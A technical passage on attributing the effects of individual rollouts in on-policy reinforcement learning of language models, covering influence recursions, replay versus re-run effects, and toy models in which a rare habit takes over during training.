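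*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes conventional reinforcement learning as the special case in which rewards and transitions stay fixed. Training a language model against a fixed answer checker is an example. The same response to the same question gets the same reward at update 10 and at update 5,000, and the data change only because the model writes different responses.

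The two kinds of feedback also operate at different levels. According to Chen and Huang, earlier methods for performative reinforcement learning all use repeated retraining, which solves a conventional reinforcement learning problem in each round. If on-policy training solves that inner problem, the whole loop of sampling and updating runs before the environment responds. Chen and Huang's method instead estimates the full gradient, including the environment's response, by comparing the values of slightly different policies.

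Some language-model training could involve both kinds of feedback. If developers periodically retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, an early rollout can change the scoring rule as well as the later responses. A re-run would then also have to repeat the reward model's retraining, and a replay would have to keep both the recorded rewards and the recorded text.

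## Following one rollout through the rest of a run

A training run applies the update map thousands of times, so the effect of one rollout on the final model depends on a long chain of the derivatives ∂F/∂ϑ and ∂F/∂φ. Liu and colleagues work out this chain for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO modifies. Their estimator, RL-IF, uses the records of one ordinary run to approximate how that run would have ended without a given rollout.

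### Deleting one use of a rollout

Each round of PPO takes M gradient steps on small parts of the batch, called minibatches, and usually goes through the whole batch several times. When Liu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, each round had 64 responses, minibatches of eight and four passes through the batch. Each round therefore had 32 gradient steps, and each response was used in four of them.

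RL-IF scores occurrences, and an occurrence is one rollout in one minibatch. Let θ(t, j) be the parameters after step j of round t. The policy that generates the batch for round t is θ(t, 0), which is also the result of the previous round. Suppose that a rollout z is in the minibatch for step l of round k, and that the run ends after round T. The leave-one-out measure, RL-LOO, is

RL-LOO(z) = f(θ̃(T, M)) − f(θ(T, M))

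θ̃ denotes the parameters of a run in which step l of round k omits z and the altered model generates every later batch. A positive value means the deletion raised the trait. The total effect has the opposite sign because it subtracts the trait's value in the run without z from its value in the run with z.

The same response is used four times, so deleting one use leaves the other three in place. As long as the effects are small, adding the scores of all four uses gives the effect of the whole rollout.

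The deletion also removes only the gradient of z. The other rollouts keep their advantages, and the step still divides by the original minibatch size. For example, in the GRPO group with one right answer out of 16, deleting the right answer leaves the other 15 advantages at −0.26 instead of changing them to zero. The comparison is therefore with a model that generated the rollout and scored it as usual but didn't learn from it. Rege uses the same convention and also averages over chance. The history up to and including the occurrence stays fixed, and the effect is the difference in the average final trait over all possible futures from that point.

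### From a deletion to a recursion

To avoid retraining for every rollout, Liu and colleagues replace the deletion with a gradual change in weight. They multiply the gradient of z by 1 − ε:

θ(k, l) = θ(k, l−1) − (η/b) [Σ ∇ℓ(x) + (1 − ε) ∇ℓ(z)], summed over the other rollouts x in the minibatch

The step size is η, the minibatch size is b, and ℓ is the training loss on one rollout. Setting ε to 0 gives the actual run, and setting it to 1 deletes the occurrence. Let Δ(t, j) be the derivative of θ(t, j) with respect to ε at ε = 0. This is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it measures how quickly each parameter moves as z loses weight. At the step that used z,

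Δ(k, l) = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z)

This is the change that z made to the parameters, with the sign reversed. It is exact so far because the step is linear in ε.

Each later step applies the update map to two inputs, and the deletion has moved both. The next parameters are F(θ(t, j−1), θ(t, 0)), and the chain rule gives

Δ(t, j) = A(t, j) Δ(t, j−1) + B(t, j) Δ(t, 0)

A(t, j) = ∂F/∂ϑ = I − (η/b) Σ ∇²ℓ(x)

B(t, j) = ∂F/∂φ = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

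Both sums run over the minibatch for step j of round t. I is the identity matrix, ∇²ℓ(x) is the Hessian of the loss on x, and P(x) is the probability that the policy θ(t, 0) generates x. The matrix A is unrelated to the advantage A(y). These are the same two derivatives as before, with a general loss in place of the advantage-weighted log-probability. The size of each depends on how one writes that loss.

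A carries the perturbation through an update on the recorded minibatch. B carries it through the sampling of that minibatch.

B multiplies Δ(t, 0) rather than Δ(t, j−1) because all the minibatches in a round are sampled from the policy at the start of that round. B is zero in round k, where z has no effect on sampling.

At the end of the run, the estimate of RL-LOO is

RL-IF(z) = ∇f · Δ(T, M)

The trait f can be any differentiable function of the parameters. If f is the share of responses that show a habit, we can estimate its gradient with the score function by sampling responses from the final model and averaging ∇log π(y), counting responses without the habit as zero. Liu and colleagues were interested in performance, so they used a function whose gradient at the final policy is the negative of the expected reward's gradient.

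### Why recorded rollouts can be enough

B describes how a different model would have sampled, but its formula uses only rollouts from the original model. Rege proves when this substitution is possible. The learner must affect future data only through its own choices, and the probabilities of those choices must be known. One can then reweight each recorded future by how much more or less likely the altered learner was to produce it than the original learner. Training a language model on fixed prompts with a fixed answer checker meets these conditions, as long as the original model gave some probability to everything the altered model might write.

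If the environment responds to the learner in an unknown way, replay cannot determine the total effect. Rege constructs a learner with two rounds in which the second outcome is 1 with probability σ(γθ) and otherwise 0. σ is the logistic function, θ is the learner's state after the first round, and the final trait equals the second outcome. In the actual run θ is 0, so the outcome is 1 half the time for every value of γ. Replay keeps the recorded outcome, so changing the weight of the first round never changes the trait. When the outcome can respond, the effect per unit of weight is γ/4. Environments with different values of γ therefore produce identical logs and replay results but have different total effects. For a language model, the network itself determines the equivalent of γ.

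Even so, an estimate of B from recorded data can be noisy. It is right on average, but if 1% of responses show a habit, about 92% of minibatches of eight contain no example of it. In tasks with many actions, Liu and colleagues make a further approximation. They score each action separately and use its probability in the given state as P, which ignores that a changed policy also reaches different states. This problem doesn't arise with whole responses to fixed prompts.

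### Paths through the recursion

The recursion is easiest to follow with one gradient step per round. The policy that samples the batch is then also the one that the step updates, so each round multiplies the perturbation by A + B. Over the two rounds after the deletion, the multiplier is

(A₂ + B₂)(A₁ + B₁) = A₂A₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁ + B₂B₁

Each product on the right represents one path by which the deletion affects the final parameters. Suppose the model has a single parameter, with A = 0.98 and B = 0.05 in every round.

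| Path | Product | Multiple of the original perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Through recorded data in both rounds | A₂A₁ | 0.9604 |
| Through changed sampling in the first round only | A₂B₁ | 0.0490 |
| Through changed sampling in the second round only | B₂A₁ | 0.0490 |
| Through changed sampling in both rounds | B₂B₁ | 0.0025 |

The path made only of A factors is the direct effect, since replay lets the perturbation pass through later updates but keeps the data as recorded. Every path with at least one B belongs to the feedback effect, even if it also contains A factors. In A₂B₁, for example, a change in the first batch shifts the parameters, and that shift then passes through an update on the recorded second batch.

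With n later rounds there are 2ⁿ paths, and only one is direct. After 50 rounds with the same values, the direct effect is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36 times the original perturbation, while the total effect is 1.03⁵⁰, or 4.38 times. Feedback accounts for 92% of the total, even though B is about a twentieth of A. Paths with exactly one B contribute 0.93 times the original perturbation, so most of the feedback comes from paths that go through changed data two or more times.

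Feedback would be negative (B < 0) if the responses that the perturbation makes more common had negative advantages. With B = −0.05, the total after 50 rounds is 0.03, much less than the direct effect of 0.36.

When a round has several gradient steps, changed sampling enters at each of them. Let A(t) be the product A(t, M) … A(t, 1), which carries a perturbation through the whole of round t on recorded data. The full multiplier for the round is

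C(t) = A(t) + Σ A(t, M) … A(t, q+1) B(t, q), summed over the steps q

and the complete estimate is

RL-IF(z) = ∇fᵀ C(T) … C(k+1) A(k, M) … A(k, l+1) (η/b) ∇ℓ(z)

Read from right to left, the formula takes the reversed push from z, carries it through the rest of its own round and each later round, and measures the result against the trait. Setting every B to zero gives RL-IF-opt, which estimates the direct effect. The difference between the full formula and RL-IF-opt estimates the feedback effect. Liu and colleagues use RL-IF-opt to choose training data because it takes less computation and was about as accurate in two of the three tasks where they compared them.

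One can sort the feedback paths by the round in which changed sampling first plays a part. The feedback multiplier is the sum, over all later rounds s, of

C(T) … C(s+1) [C(s) − A(s)] A(s−1) … A(k+1)

Before round s, the perturbation travels only through updates on recorded data. In round s it changes what the model samples, and after that it can travel either way. Rege derives a decomposition with the same structure, but keeps the exact average outcome after every possible batch, whereas RL-IF uses a linear approximation. The contribution of round s then depends on how much of the perturbation survives to that round, how strongly the next batch responds to it, and how much the final trait depends on which batch the model draws. If any of these is zero, the round adds no feedback. If a rollout's perturbation has faded after ten rounds, it can't start new feedback in round 11, although the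 changes it made to earlier batches may still affect the final trait.

### Scoring every rollout in one backward pass

Following the recursion forwards would take a separate calculation for each occurrence, so DeepSeek's run, with about 5.3 million rollouts, would need millions of calculations. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using an adjoint method, which works backwards from the trait. The backward pass keeps a vector U, which measures how much a small change in each parameter at the current point of the run would change the final trait.

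1. Start at the end of the run with U = ∇f.
2. Score each rollout in the last minibatch as (η/b) U · ∇ℓ(z).
3. Add BᵀU to a running total V for the round, and then replace U with AᵀU, which moves it back by one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the earlier minibatches of the round.
5. At the start of the round, add V to U, reset V to zero, and continue with the previous round.

V remains separate until the start of the round because a rollout can't affect the sampling of its own batch.

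The sampling term has a useful interpretation. Let c(x) = −(η/b) U · ∇ℓ(x), which is the estimated contribution of a later rollout x to the final trait. Then

BᵀU = Σ c(x) ∇log P(x)

This is a policy gradient with each rollout's contribution to the trait in place of its reward. It points in the direction of earlier parameter changes that would have made trait-raising rollouts more common. An earlier rollout gets credit if its update moved the model in that direction. So when thousands of late rollouts reinforce a habit, RL-IF scores each of them for its own gradient and also scores the earlier rollouts for making the late ones more likely.

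For a model with a billion parameters, the matrix A would have 10¹⁸ entries, but the pass never has to construct it. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector directly, which takes as much computation as a few gradient calculations. Multiplying by Bᵀ takes an inner product for each rollout and a weighted sum of score vectors. The pass does need every batch and the parameters at every update, so a run like DeepSeek's would require storing or recomputing 10,400 versions of the model.

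The measured running times come from much shorter stretches of training. In six control and navigation tasks, Liu and colleagues applied the version without B to windows of at most five rounds. Scoring took between 36% and 83% as long as generating the data and training on them. For the language model, they used windows of two rounds in a run of 300, trained only a small set of added parameters, and replaced the Hessian with an approximation that needs only vector products that take little compute. Scoring the rollouts and then retraining without the harmful ones made each step take about 1.5 times as long as in standard training. No one has yet reported a pass over an entire language-model run with the sampling term included.

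### When the first-order estimate is accurate

RL-IF extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a full deletion. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error in the final parameters, under the following assumptions:

- The gradient of the loss on any rollout has norm at most G, and its Hessian has norm at most Λ.
- The Hessian changes by at most L_H times the size of any change in the parameters.
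- The score ∇log P has norm at most S, and the second derivative of log P has norm at most L_P.
- In every round from k onwards, the step size η is at most 1/(Mκ(T − k)), where κ = Λ + GS.

If θ̃ − θ is the true change in the final parameters, then

‖(θ̃ − θ) − Δ(T, M)‖ ≤ C/(M²b²), where C = 4e⁶ G² (L_H + κS + G L_P)/κ³

The proof bounds the size of the perturbation throughout the run. The perturbation starts at no more than ηG/b, and each update multiplies it by at most 1 + ηκ. The condition on the step size keeps the total growth below e², or about 7.4. Each update also adds an error proportional to the square of the perturbation. The perturbation is at most of order 1/(Mb), so the error is at most of order 1/(M²b²). Doubling the minibatch size therefore halves the bound on a rollout's effect and quarters the bound on the error.

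The step-size condition is strict for long runs. For a rollout in the first of DeepSeek's roughly 650 rounds, each with 16 updates, ηκ would have to be below about 1/10,400. The condition also excludes strong, lasting feedback. In the one-parameter example, ηκ is at least 0.07, so the condition can hold for at most 14 later rounds. By then the total effect is only about twice the direct effect. The theorem is therefore least informative for an early rollout that starts a self-reinforcing habit, where the two effects differ most.

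The proof also treats later batches as infinitely large, which removes chance from them. In an actual run, a slightly altered model may sample a rare response that the original model never produced, and a first-order estimate based on the recorded batch can't account for that response. This problem is smaller when estimating an average over many re-runs, but it remains if the trait responds non-linearly to rare events.

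The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. With Adam, deleting a rollout also changes the scale of later steps, and neither A nor B includes this effect. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they used Adam in several of their experiments, including the one with the language model. They also chose a form of PPO with a KL penalty because the more common form clips large policy changes, which makes the loss non-smooth.

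### Stopping at the end of the round

The local attribution score of Hu and colleagues covers a much shorter stretch of the chain. For a record z in round k, it is the TracIn sum

I(z) = Σ ∇f(θ(k, j)) · ∇L(θ(k, j), z), summed over the steps j of round k that used z

L is the PPO objective, which training maximises, so a positive score means the record supported the trait. The formula contains neither A nor B, and it covers nothing after the end of the round. It therefore leaves out all of the feedback and also part of the direct effect, since thousands of later updates on recorded data can weaken a rollout's effect.

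The local score can still show which records reinforce a behaviour at different stages of training. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. At first, the highest-scoring records were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the top records came mainly from situations similar to the one being studied. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated the ranking.

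Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". They attribute this partly to TracIn but mainly to the difficulty of tracing causes through the loop between data and model. When they removed all the records with negative scores from a single round and repeated that round from the same starting point, the resulting policy consistently had higher returns. This supports the score as a guide to the next checkpoint, but it doesn't show how the deletions would affect the end of the run. In a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found individual samples that looked harmful over a short horizon but were beneficial over a longer one.

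Rege places local methods on a scale between replay and a full re-run, which gives them a clearer meaning. At depth L, a deletion can affect the sampling of data for the next L rounds. After that, an unaltered learner with the same data history generates the batches, and the altered learner continues to train on them. Depth L therefore includes only the feedback that starts within L rounds. The largest depth gives the total effect. Depth zero gives the replay effect averaged over all the futures that the original run might have had, whereas the direct effect of a rollout in one particular run uses only the future that the run recorded. If one can bound the omitted feedback, one can choose the smallest depth that keeps the error acceptable. On this reading, the local score is a proxy for a shallow version of the measure, with a nearby checkpoint in place of the final model.

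### Keeping the later batches fixed

Replay leave-one-out deletes a sample and replays the rest of the run without letting the remaining data change. This isolates the sample's direct effect beyond a single round. As before, the result is the effect of removing the sample, so its sign is the opposite of the sample's contribution. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by four of the researchers behind RL-IF, introduced the measure.

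Fixing the batches makes attribution much easier, because supervised learning methods that follow a perturbation through training apply unchanged. It also removes most of the randomness. If the minibatches come in the same order, two replays differ only because of the deletion, so a single replay can measure an effect that would otherwise require averaging over many re-runs. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* reports a strong correlation between its estimates and actual leave-one-out retraining. The retraining used fixed batches, so this result supports the estimates of the direct effect but does not measure the feedback effect.

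The RFT-Inf method measures the influence of a training example, which is a larger unit than a rollout. In *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) define this influence as the change in the final training reward from removing the example. In this kind of training, an example is typically a prompt with a checkable answer, so removing it also removes every rollout the model would have written in response. Taken literally, the definition describes a total effect, because a model trained without the prompt would also answer the remaining prompts differently.

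Tan and colleagues derive their estimator by working backwards through the optimisation, using first-order approximations between neighbouring steps. The resulting score measures how well an example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all the training examples. Like TracIn's score, it is higher for examples that push the model in a useful direction at the time of the update. It has no separate term for how that push changes the rollouts in later batches, so it is closer to an estimate of immediate direct effects than of the total effect in their definition.

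## A worked example: a habit that starts in one rollout in a hundred

A model with a single parameter is simple enough to follow by hand through a whole run. Suppose it answers one prompt, and each response either shows a habit or doesn't. Responses with the habit earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The calculations below apply the recursion to this toy model and are exact for it in the limit of small steps and large batches, but they don't measure anything about a real training run.

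### One habit and one parameter

Let θ be the log-odds of the habit, so that the trait rate is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A rate of 1% corresponds to θ = −4.6, and a rate of 50% to θ = 0. The update uses the raw reward without a baseline, which affects the split between direct and feedback effects.

In a large batch, a share p_φ of the responses shows the habit. Each of these pushes θ up in proportion to 1 − p_ϑ, which is the derivative of log p_ϑ. The other responses have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing. The update map is therefore

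F(ϑ, φ) = ϑ + η p_φ (1 − p_ϑ)

and its two derivatives, when both policies have the same rate p, are

A = 1 − ηp²(1 − p)

B = ηp(1 − p)²

A is slightly below 1 because a model that already favours the habit learns less from one more example of it. B is positive because such a model also writes more examples of the habit. At p = 1%, B is 99 times as large as 1 − A. They are equal at p = 50%, and above that 1 − A is larger.

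In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found the same two factors in a similar problem. A supervised learner that sees the right answer every time gets a learning signal proportional to 1 − p, while a learner that has to produce the right answer to earn a reward gets one proportional to p(1 − p). They trace the extra factor of p to the on-policy data.

### How far a nudge grows

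If the steps are small, we can treat training as continuous and count 1/η updates as one unit of time. Then θ rises at the rate p(1 − p), and p rises at the rate [p(1 − p)]². In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive an equation for GRPO with the same squared factor, multiplied by the gap in average advantage between good and bad responses, which is 1 in the toy model.

Now add a small amount δ to θ when the habit's rate is p₀, and measure what is left of it when the original run reaches p₁. Under replay, δ shrinks at the rate p²(1 − p)δ. Dividing by the rate at which p rises gives a loss of δ/(1 − p) per unit of p, so δ stays proportional to 1 − p. Under a re-run, the nudged and original models follow the same equation from slightly different starting points, and the distance between them stays proportional to their speed, p(1 − p). The nudge therefore grows or shrinks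 by these factors:

direct: (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

total: p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₀(1 − p₀)]

For a nudge at p₀ = 1%, this gives:

| Rate when measured | Direct effect (replay) | Total effect (re-run) | Feedback effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.505 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| 90% | 0.101 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

The figures are multiples of the original change in log-odds. For example, adding 0.01 to θ at the start raises the habit's rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. When the original run reaches 50%, the nudged run's rate is about 6.3 percentage points higher if it generates its own data, and 0.13 points higher if it trains on the recorded batches.

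Dividing the first formula by the second gives the direct effect's share of the total, p₀/p₁. If a habit has become 50 times as common since the nudge, only a fiftieth of the nudge's effect is direct. If the habit appears in 40% of rollouts at the time of the nudge and 50% when the effect is measured, the direct share is 80%.

Feedback dominates early because the habit is rare. At 1%, almost no responses help the model learn the habit, so the supply of examples limits progress, and a nudge increases that supply. Replay leaves out the extra examples. Once most responses show the habit, further examples teach the model little, and the unnudged run starts to catch up. The total effect therefore peaks at 50% and returns to its original size at 99%.

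### A change in when, but not whether

In this model the habit takes over with or without a nudge, which only moves the run forwards or backwards along the same path. With a step size of 0.1, the habit takes about 1,080 updates to get from 1% to 50%, and about 950 of those are needed to reach 10%. Adding 0.01 to θ at the start makes the run reach every later rate about ten updates sooner. This makes a visible difference to the rate around 50%, where it is rising fastest, and almost none at 99%.

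The same reasoning applies to a single rollout. In a batch of 512, a rollout that shows the habit supplies 1/(512p) of the expected update. Deleting one at p = 1% therefore delays everything afterwards by about a fifth of an update, and deleting one at 50% delays it by 1/256 of an update. Under replay, the two deletions have the same effect on the final log-odds, because the early rollout's larger push has shrunk to the size of the later one's by the end of training. So replay gives early and late rollouts equal scores, while a re-run gives the early one 50 times the score of one at the end. These are the effects of deleting one rollout at a time, and adding them up over many rollouts raises further problems.

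Large nudges follow the same pattern, but the linear formulas no longer give the right effect size. Suppose an intervention doubles the habit from 1% to 2%. When the original run reaches 50%, the altered run is at 58% under replay and at 98% under a re-run. The linear formula gives a log-odds increase of 17.8 for the re-run relative to the original, but the actual increase is 3.8 because the habit has already begun to saturate. A first-order estimate such as RL-IF would have the right sign but be almost five times too large.

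Whether a difference in timing matters depends on when training stops. If the run ends after 500 updates, the original model shows the habit in 2% of responses and the model that started at 2% shows it in 19%. Training both for another few thousand updates would show that the intervention only made the habit appear earlier, but someone who saw only the two models at 500 updates might conclude that the intervention had caused it.

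Rad and colleagues similarly distinguish the speed of learning from its outcome, but for errors in the grader instead of nudges to the model. In their analysis, a grader that sometimes passes bad responses and fails good ones slows training, but the policy still ends up in the same place as long as the grader passes good responses more often than bad ones. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial grading errors. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the grader was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

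The toy model also bears on when the sampling effect becomes larger than the optimization effect, which Liu and colleagues leave open. They prove that the sampling effect can remain a modest correction over many rounds, but their theorem assumes that step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/n in the nth round after the deletion. Under that assumption and the theorem's limit on initial step size, the habit in the toy model would need at least 300 billion rounds to go from 1% to 50% of rollouts. The assumption, like the step-size condition on their error bound, therefore excludes a rare habit that takes over within an ordinary run, which is the case where feedback dominates in the toy model.

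### Two habits with the same reward

The result changes if two habits compete. Give the model three possible responses with logits θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, so that each response's share pᵢ is proportional to e^(θᵢ). The first two responses show different habits and earn a reward of 1. The third shows neither and earns 0. Following the exact gradient of the expected reward, the logits change at these rates:

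θ₁: p₁p₃

θ₂: p₂p₃

θ₃: −p₃(p₁ + p₂)

Each habit grows in proportion to its own share, so the more common one grows faster. The quantity e^(−θ₁) falls at the rate e^(−θ₁)p₁p₃. Since p₁ is e^(θ₁) divided by the sum Z of all three exponentials, that rate is p₃/Z. The same calculation for e^(−θ₂) also gives p₃/Z. Both quantities fall at the same speed, and the difference between them never changes:

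e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₂) = constant

Suppose the logits start at 0.1, 0 and 5, which makes the constant −0.095. As the two habits spread, both exponentials shrink but still differ by 0.095, so their ratio grows. This ratio is how many times as common the first habit is as the second.

| Neither habit | First habit | Second habit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 0.73% | 0.66% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 |
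| 4% | 71% | 24% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 13 to 1 |

The lead keeps growing for as long as some responses show neither habit, although each further increase takes longer because those responses become scarce.

An early nudge now affects which habit ends up more common. If the starting logits were 0, 0.1 and 5, the second habit would have the 71% share. If they were 0, 0 and 5, both habits would reach 48%. Longer training makes the difference larger, whereas with a single habit it undid the difference.

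Replay misses this effect almost completely. Suppose we add a tiny amount to the first logit at the start of the level run. By the time only 4% of responses show neither habit, a re-run has multiplied the gap between the two logits by about 12, while under replay less than a thousandth of the gap is left. The recorded batches contain both habits in equal numbers, so they keep training the nudged model back towards an even split. An investigator who relied on replay would conclude that the nudge had no influence on which habit became more common.

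Others have found the same rich-get-richer result in more general settings. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that under GRPO the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities grows, on average, in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. They describe the divergence as accelerating, which holds for a fixed advantage, but in the toy model the corresponding factor is p₃, which shrinks as the unrewarded response disappears. Rad and colleagues show that, among any number of equally good solutions, the one with the largest initial share eventually displaces the rest.

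A KL penalty towards the starting model changes this outcome. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a case with several equally good options and one bad one. Training without the penalty settles on a single good option, while training with it keeps the good options in their starting proportions. This is because the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), up to normalisation, where r is the response's reward, so responses with equal rewards get the same multiplier. In the toy model, the lead would return to 1.1 to 1, and a nudge to the policy during training would eventually fade if the reference model stayed the same.

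Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, observed both outcomes in Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models read a stream of letters and predicted the next one. The reward depended only on the letter's class, so letters in the same class were tied. Without a KL penalty, the models' existing preferences between tied letters grew ten- to twentyfold in log-odds. With a penalty, the preferences overshot at first, then returned to their original values within 1,000 steps for strong penalties and 10,000 for a weak one.

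Real habits rarely earn exactly the same reward. In the toy model with unequal rewards, each logit changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J), where J is the current average reward, so a habit that starts behind can overtake if it earns enough more. This may explain why the initially rarer solution style won in one of the runs in *Echo Chamber*. In most of that paper's runs, the style with the highest initial accuracy won. One model, pretrained only on solutions written as short programs, at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the explanatory text in its code, then settled on one during reinforcement learning. The two kinds presumably earned nearly the same reward, since the choice between them should have little effect on whether an answer is right.

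### What the toy model leaves out

Both calculations use the average update and ignore sampling noise. In a batch of 512, the two competing habits would appear about 3.8 and 3.4 times on average, each with a standard deviation of nearly 2, so the less common habit will often appear more in a particular batch. With small steps, these fluctuations mostly average out. With larger steps, an early batch that happens to favor the less common habit can outweigh the other's initial lead. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population, and note that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of rollouts per prompt.

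Noise also breaks exact ties. Lochab and colleagues trained a simple policy with three correct outputs that all started at the same probability, and GRPO concentrated probability on an arbitrary one. With noise, a nudge changes each habit's chance of becoming dominant, and measuring that change takes many re-runs. Noise matters most for rare habits, because a habit with a 0.66% share appears in only about one in ten groups of 16 responses.

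The toy model also has one prompt and a separate logit for each response, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on one prompt can therefore help or hinder a habit on another. Schaul and colleagues studied two tasks that shared a single parameter and needed opposite actions. Progress on the leading task could reverse progress on the other, which then improved very slowly because the policy rarely produced the action that earned a reward. When they replaced on-policy learning with supervised learning, the tasks still interfered, but the long periods of slow improvement disappeared. A nudge that speeds up one habit could therefore delay another by much more than the toy model predicts.

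Shared parameters can even change which habit becomes dominant. In small transformers, Li and colleagues found that preferences between tied outputs at first grew separately for each input, as they do in the toy model. Then a shift common to all inputs took over, and the networks produced the same output from each class whatever the preceding text, even where they had initially favored a different one. Training with the exact gradient produced the same collapse, which rules out sampling noise as the cause. Training only the final layer prevented the collapse, so the shift must arise in the representations that the inputs share. The Qwen3 models never collapsed in this way, and the difference remains unexplained.

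## Why the split depends on how the update is written

In the worked example, which used the raw reward in the update, the direct effect of an early nudge was a fiftieth of the total by the time the habit had become 50 times as common. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, and many also multiply each rollout's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the probability that the current model gives the response divided by the probability that the sampling policy gave it. Neither choice changes the average on-policy update, so on average the run follows the same path and a nudge has the same total effect. But these choices can change the direct effect from almost none of the total to all of it.

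### One Hessian in two parts

Suppose the update uses r(y) − b, where b is a constant baseline. The two derivatives of the update map are then

A = I + η E[(r(y) − b) ∇²log π_θ(y)]

B = η E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)ᵀ]

They add up to I + η∇²J, where ∇²J is the Hessian of the expected reward. *A Unifying Perspective of Parametric Policy Search Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Furmston and Barber, 2012) splits ∇²J in the same way, but to build a faster optimiser. It keeps only the part with ∇²log π, because for many common policies a small enough step based on that part is certain to raise the reward.

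Subtracting a baseline b from every reward adds ηbG to A and takes ηbG away from B, so their sum is the same for every b. Here G = E[∇log π ∇log πᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution of responses reacts to a change in the parameters. The two changes cancel because G also equals −E[∇²log π], an identity given in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (Furmston and Lever, 2015). Furmston and Lever also prove a version of this result for tasks with many steps, where replacing each action's expected return with its advantage changes the two parts but not the whole Hessian.

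The baseline's effect on the split is easy to overlook because a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) notes this for the second performative term. Attribution differentiates the update once more, treating the trained model and the sampling policy as separate inputs, and the baseline cancels only when the resulting two terms are added.

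### The same run with different direct effects

In the binary model, G is p(1 − p) and ∇²J is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). At a habit rate of 90%, these are 0.09 and −0.072. Three ways of writing the update divide the −0.072η as follows:

| Update | Direct part, A − 1 | Feedback part, B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | −0.081η | +0.009η | −0.072η |
| Baseline equal to the average reward (b = p) | 0 | −0.072η | −0.072η |
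| Unclipped importance ratio | −0.072η | 0 | −0.072η |

When b = p, responses without the habit have negative advantages, so training on them also makes the habit more likely. A nudged model learns less from responses with the habit and more from those without it. These two changes cancel exactly, so under replay a nudge persists unchanged through the entire run. Furmston and Lever's analysis implies the same cancellation for any policy that applies a softmax to a linear function of its parameters, provided that the advantages average to zero in each state. Deep networks are not linear in their parameters, so the cancellation is at best approximate for them.

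These small differences per update compound over a run. The next table shows the effect over a run of a nudge made at a habit rate of 1%, as in the worked example. It adds a fourth version, where the grader gives 0 for the habit and −1 for its absence. These rewards express the same preference as 1 and 0, and are equivalent to using a baseline of 1.

| Rate when measured | Total effect | Direct, rewards 1 and 0 | Direct, rewards 0 and −1 | Direct, b = p | Direct, importance ratio |
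|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.3 | 0.505 | 50 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 0.101 | 90 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.010 | 99 | 1 | 1.0 |

At 50%, the feedback effect is +24.7 with rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that the rewards are 0 and −1, changes the effect to −24.7. So a positive feedback effect doesn't prove that the habit reinforces itself regardless of the algorithm.

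The direct effects in the table are still real, since an experimenter could measure each one by replaying that version of the training code. They differ because replay is off-policy training, in which an altered model learns from text that another model wrote. Algorithms that give identical results when a model trains on its own text can give considerably different results when it trains on another model's text.

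### Why an importance ratio makes replay imitate a re-run

With an unclipped ratio and a large batch, the update is

F(ϑ, φ) = ϑ + η Σ π_φ(y) · [π_ϑ(y) / π_φ(y)] · (r(y) − b) ∇log π_ϑ(y) = ϑ + η∇J(ϑ)

The sampling policy cancels out. In the earlier example, where a nudge doubles a habit from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2, so the five recorded responses with the habit count as ten, about as many as the nudged model would have written. Replay therefore includes the extra reinforcement that a re-run would get from extra examples, and the experimenter classifies it as a direct effect.

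*Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Tang, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same property and shows that differentiating a ratio-weighted reward estimate twice gives the full Hessian, including the part that comes from changed sampling. However, reweighting imitates changed sampling only as well as the ratio allows, and it fails in several common situations.

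A ratio can only reweight responses that are in the batch. If a habit appears in 0.1% of responses, about 60% of batches of 512 contain no example of it. Doubling the rate would raise the share of batches with at least one example from 40% to 64% in a re-run, but a replay cannot add examples to a batch that had none. The ratio is correct only on average over all the batches the original model could have written, and a replay uses only the batches from the original run.

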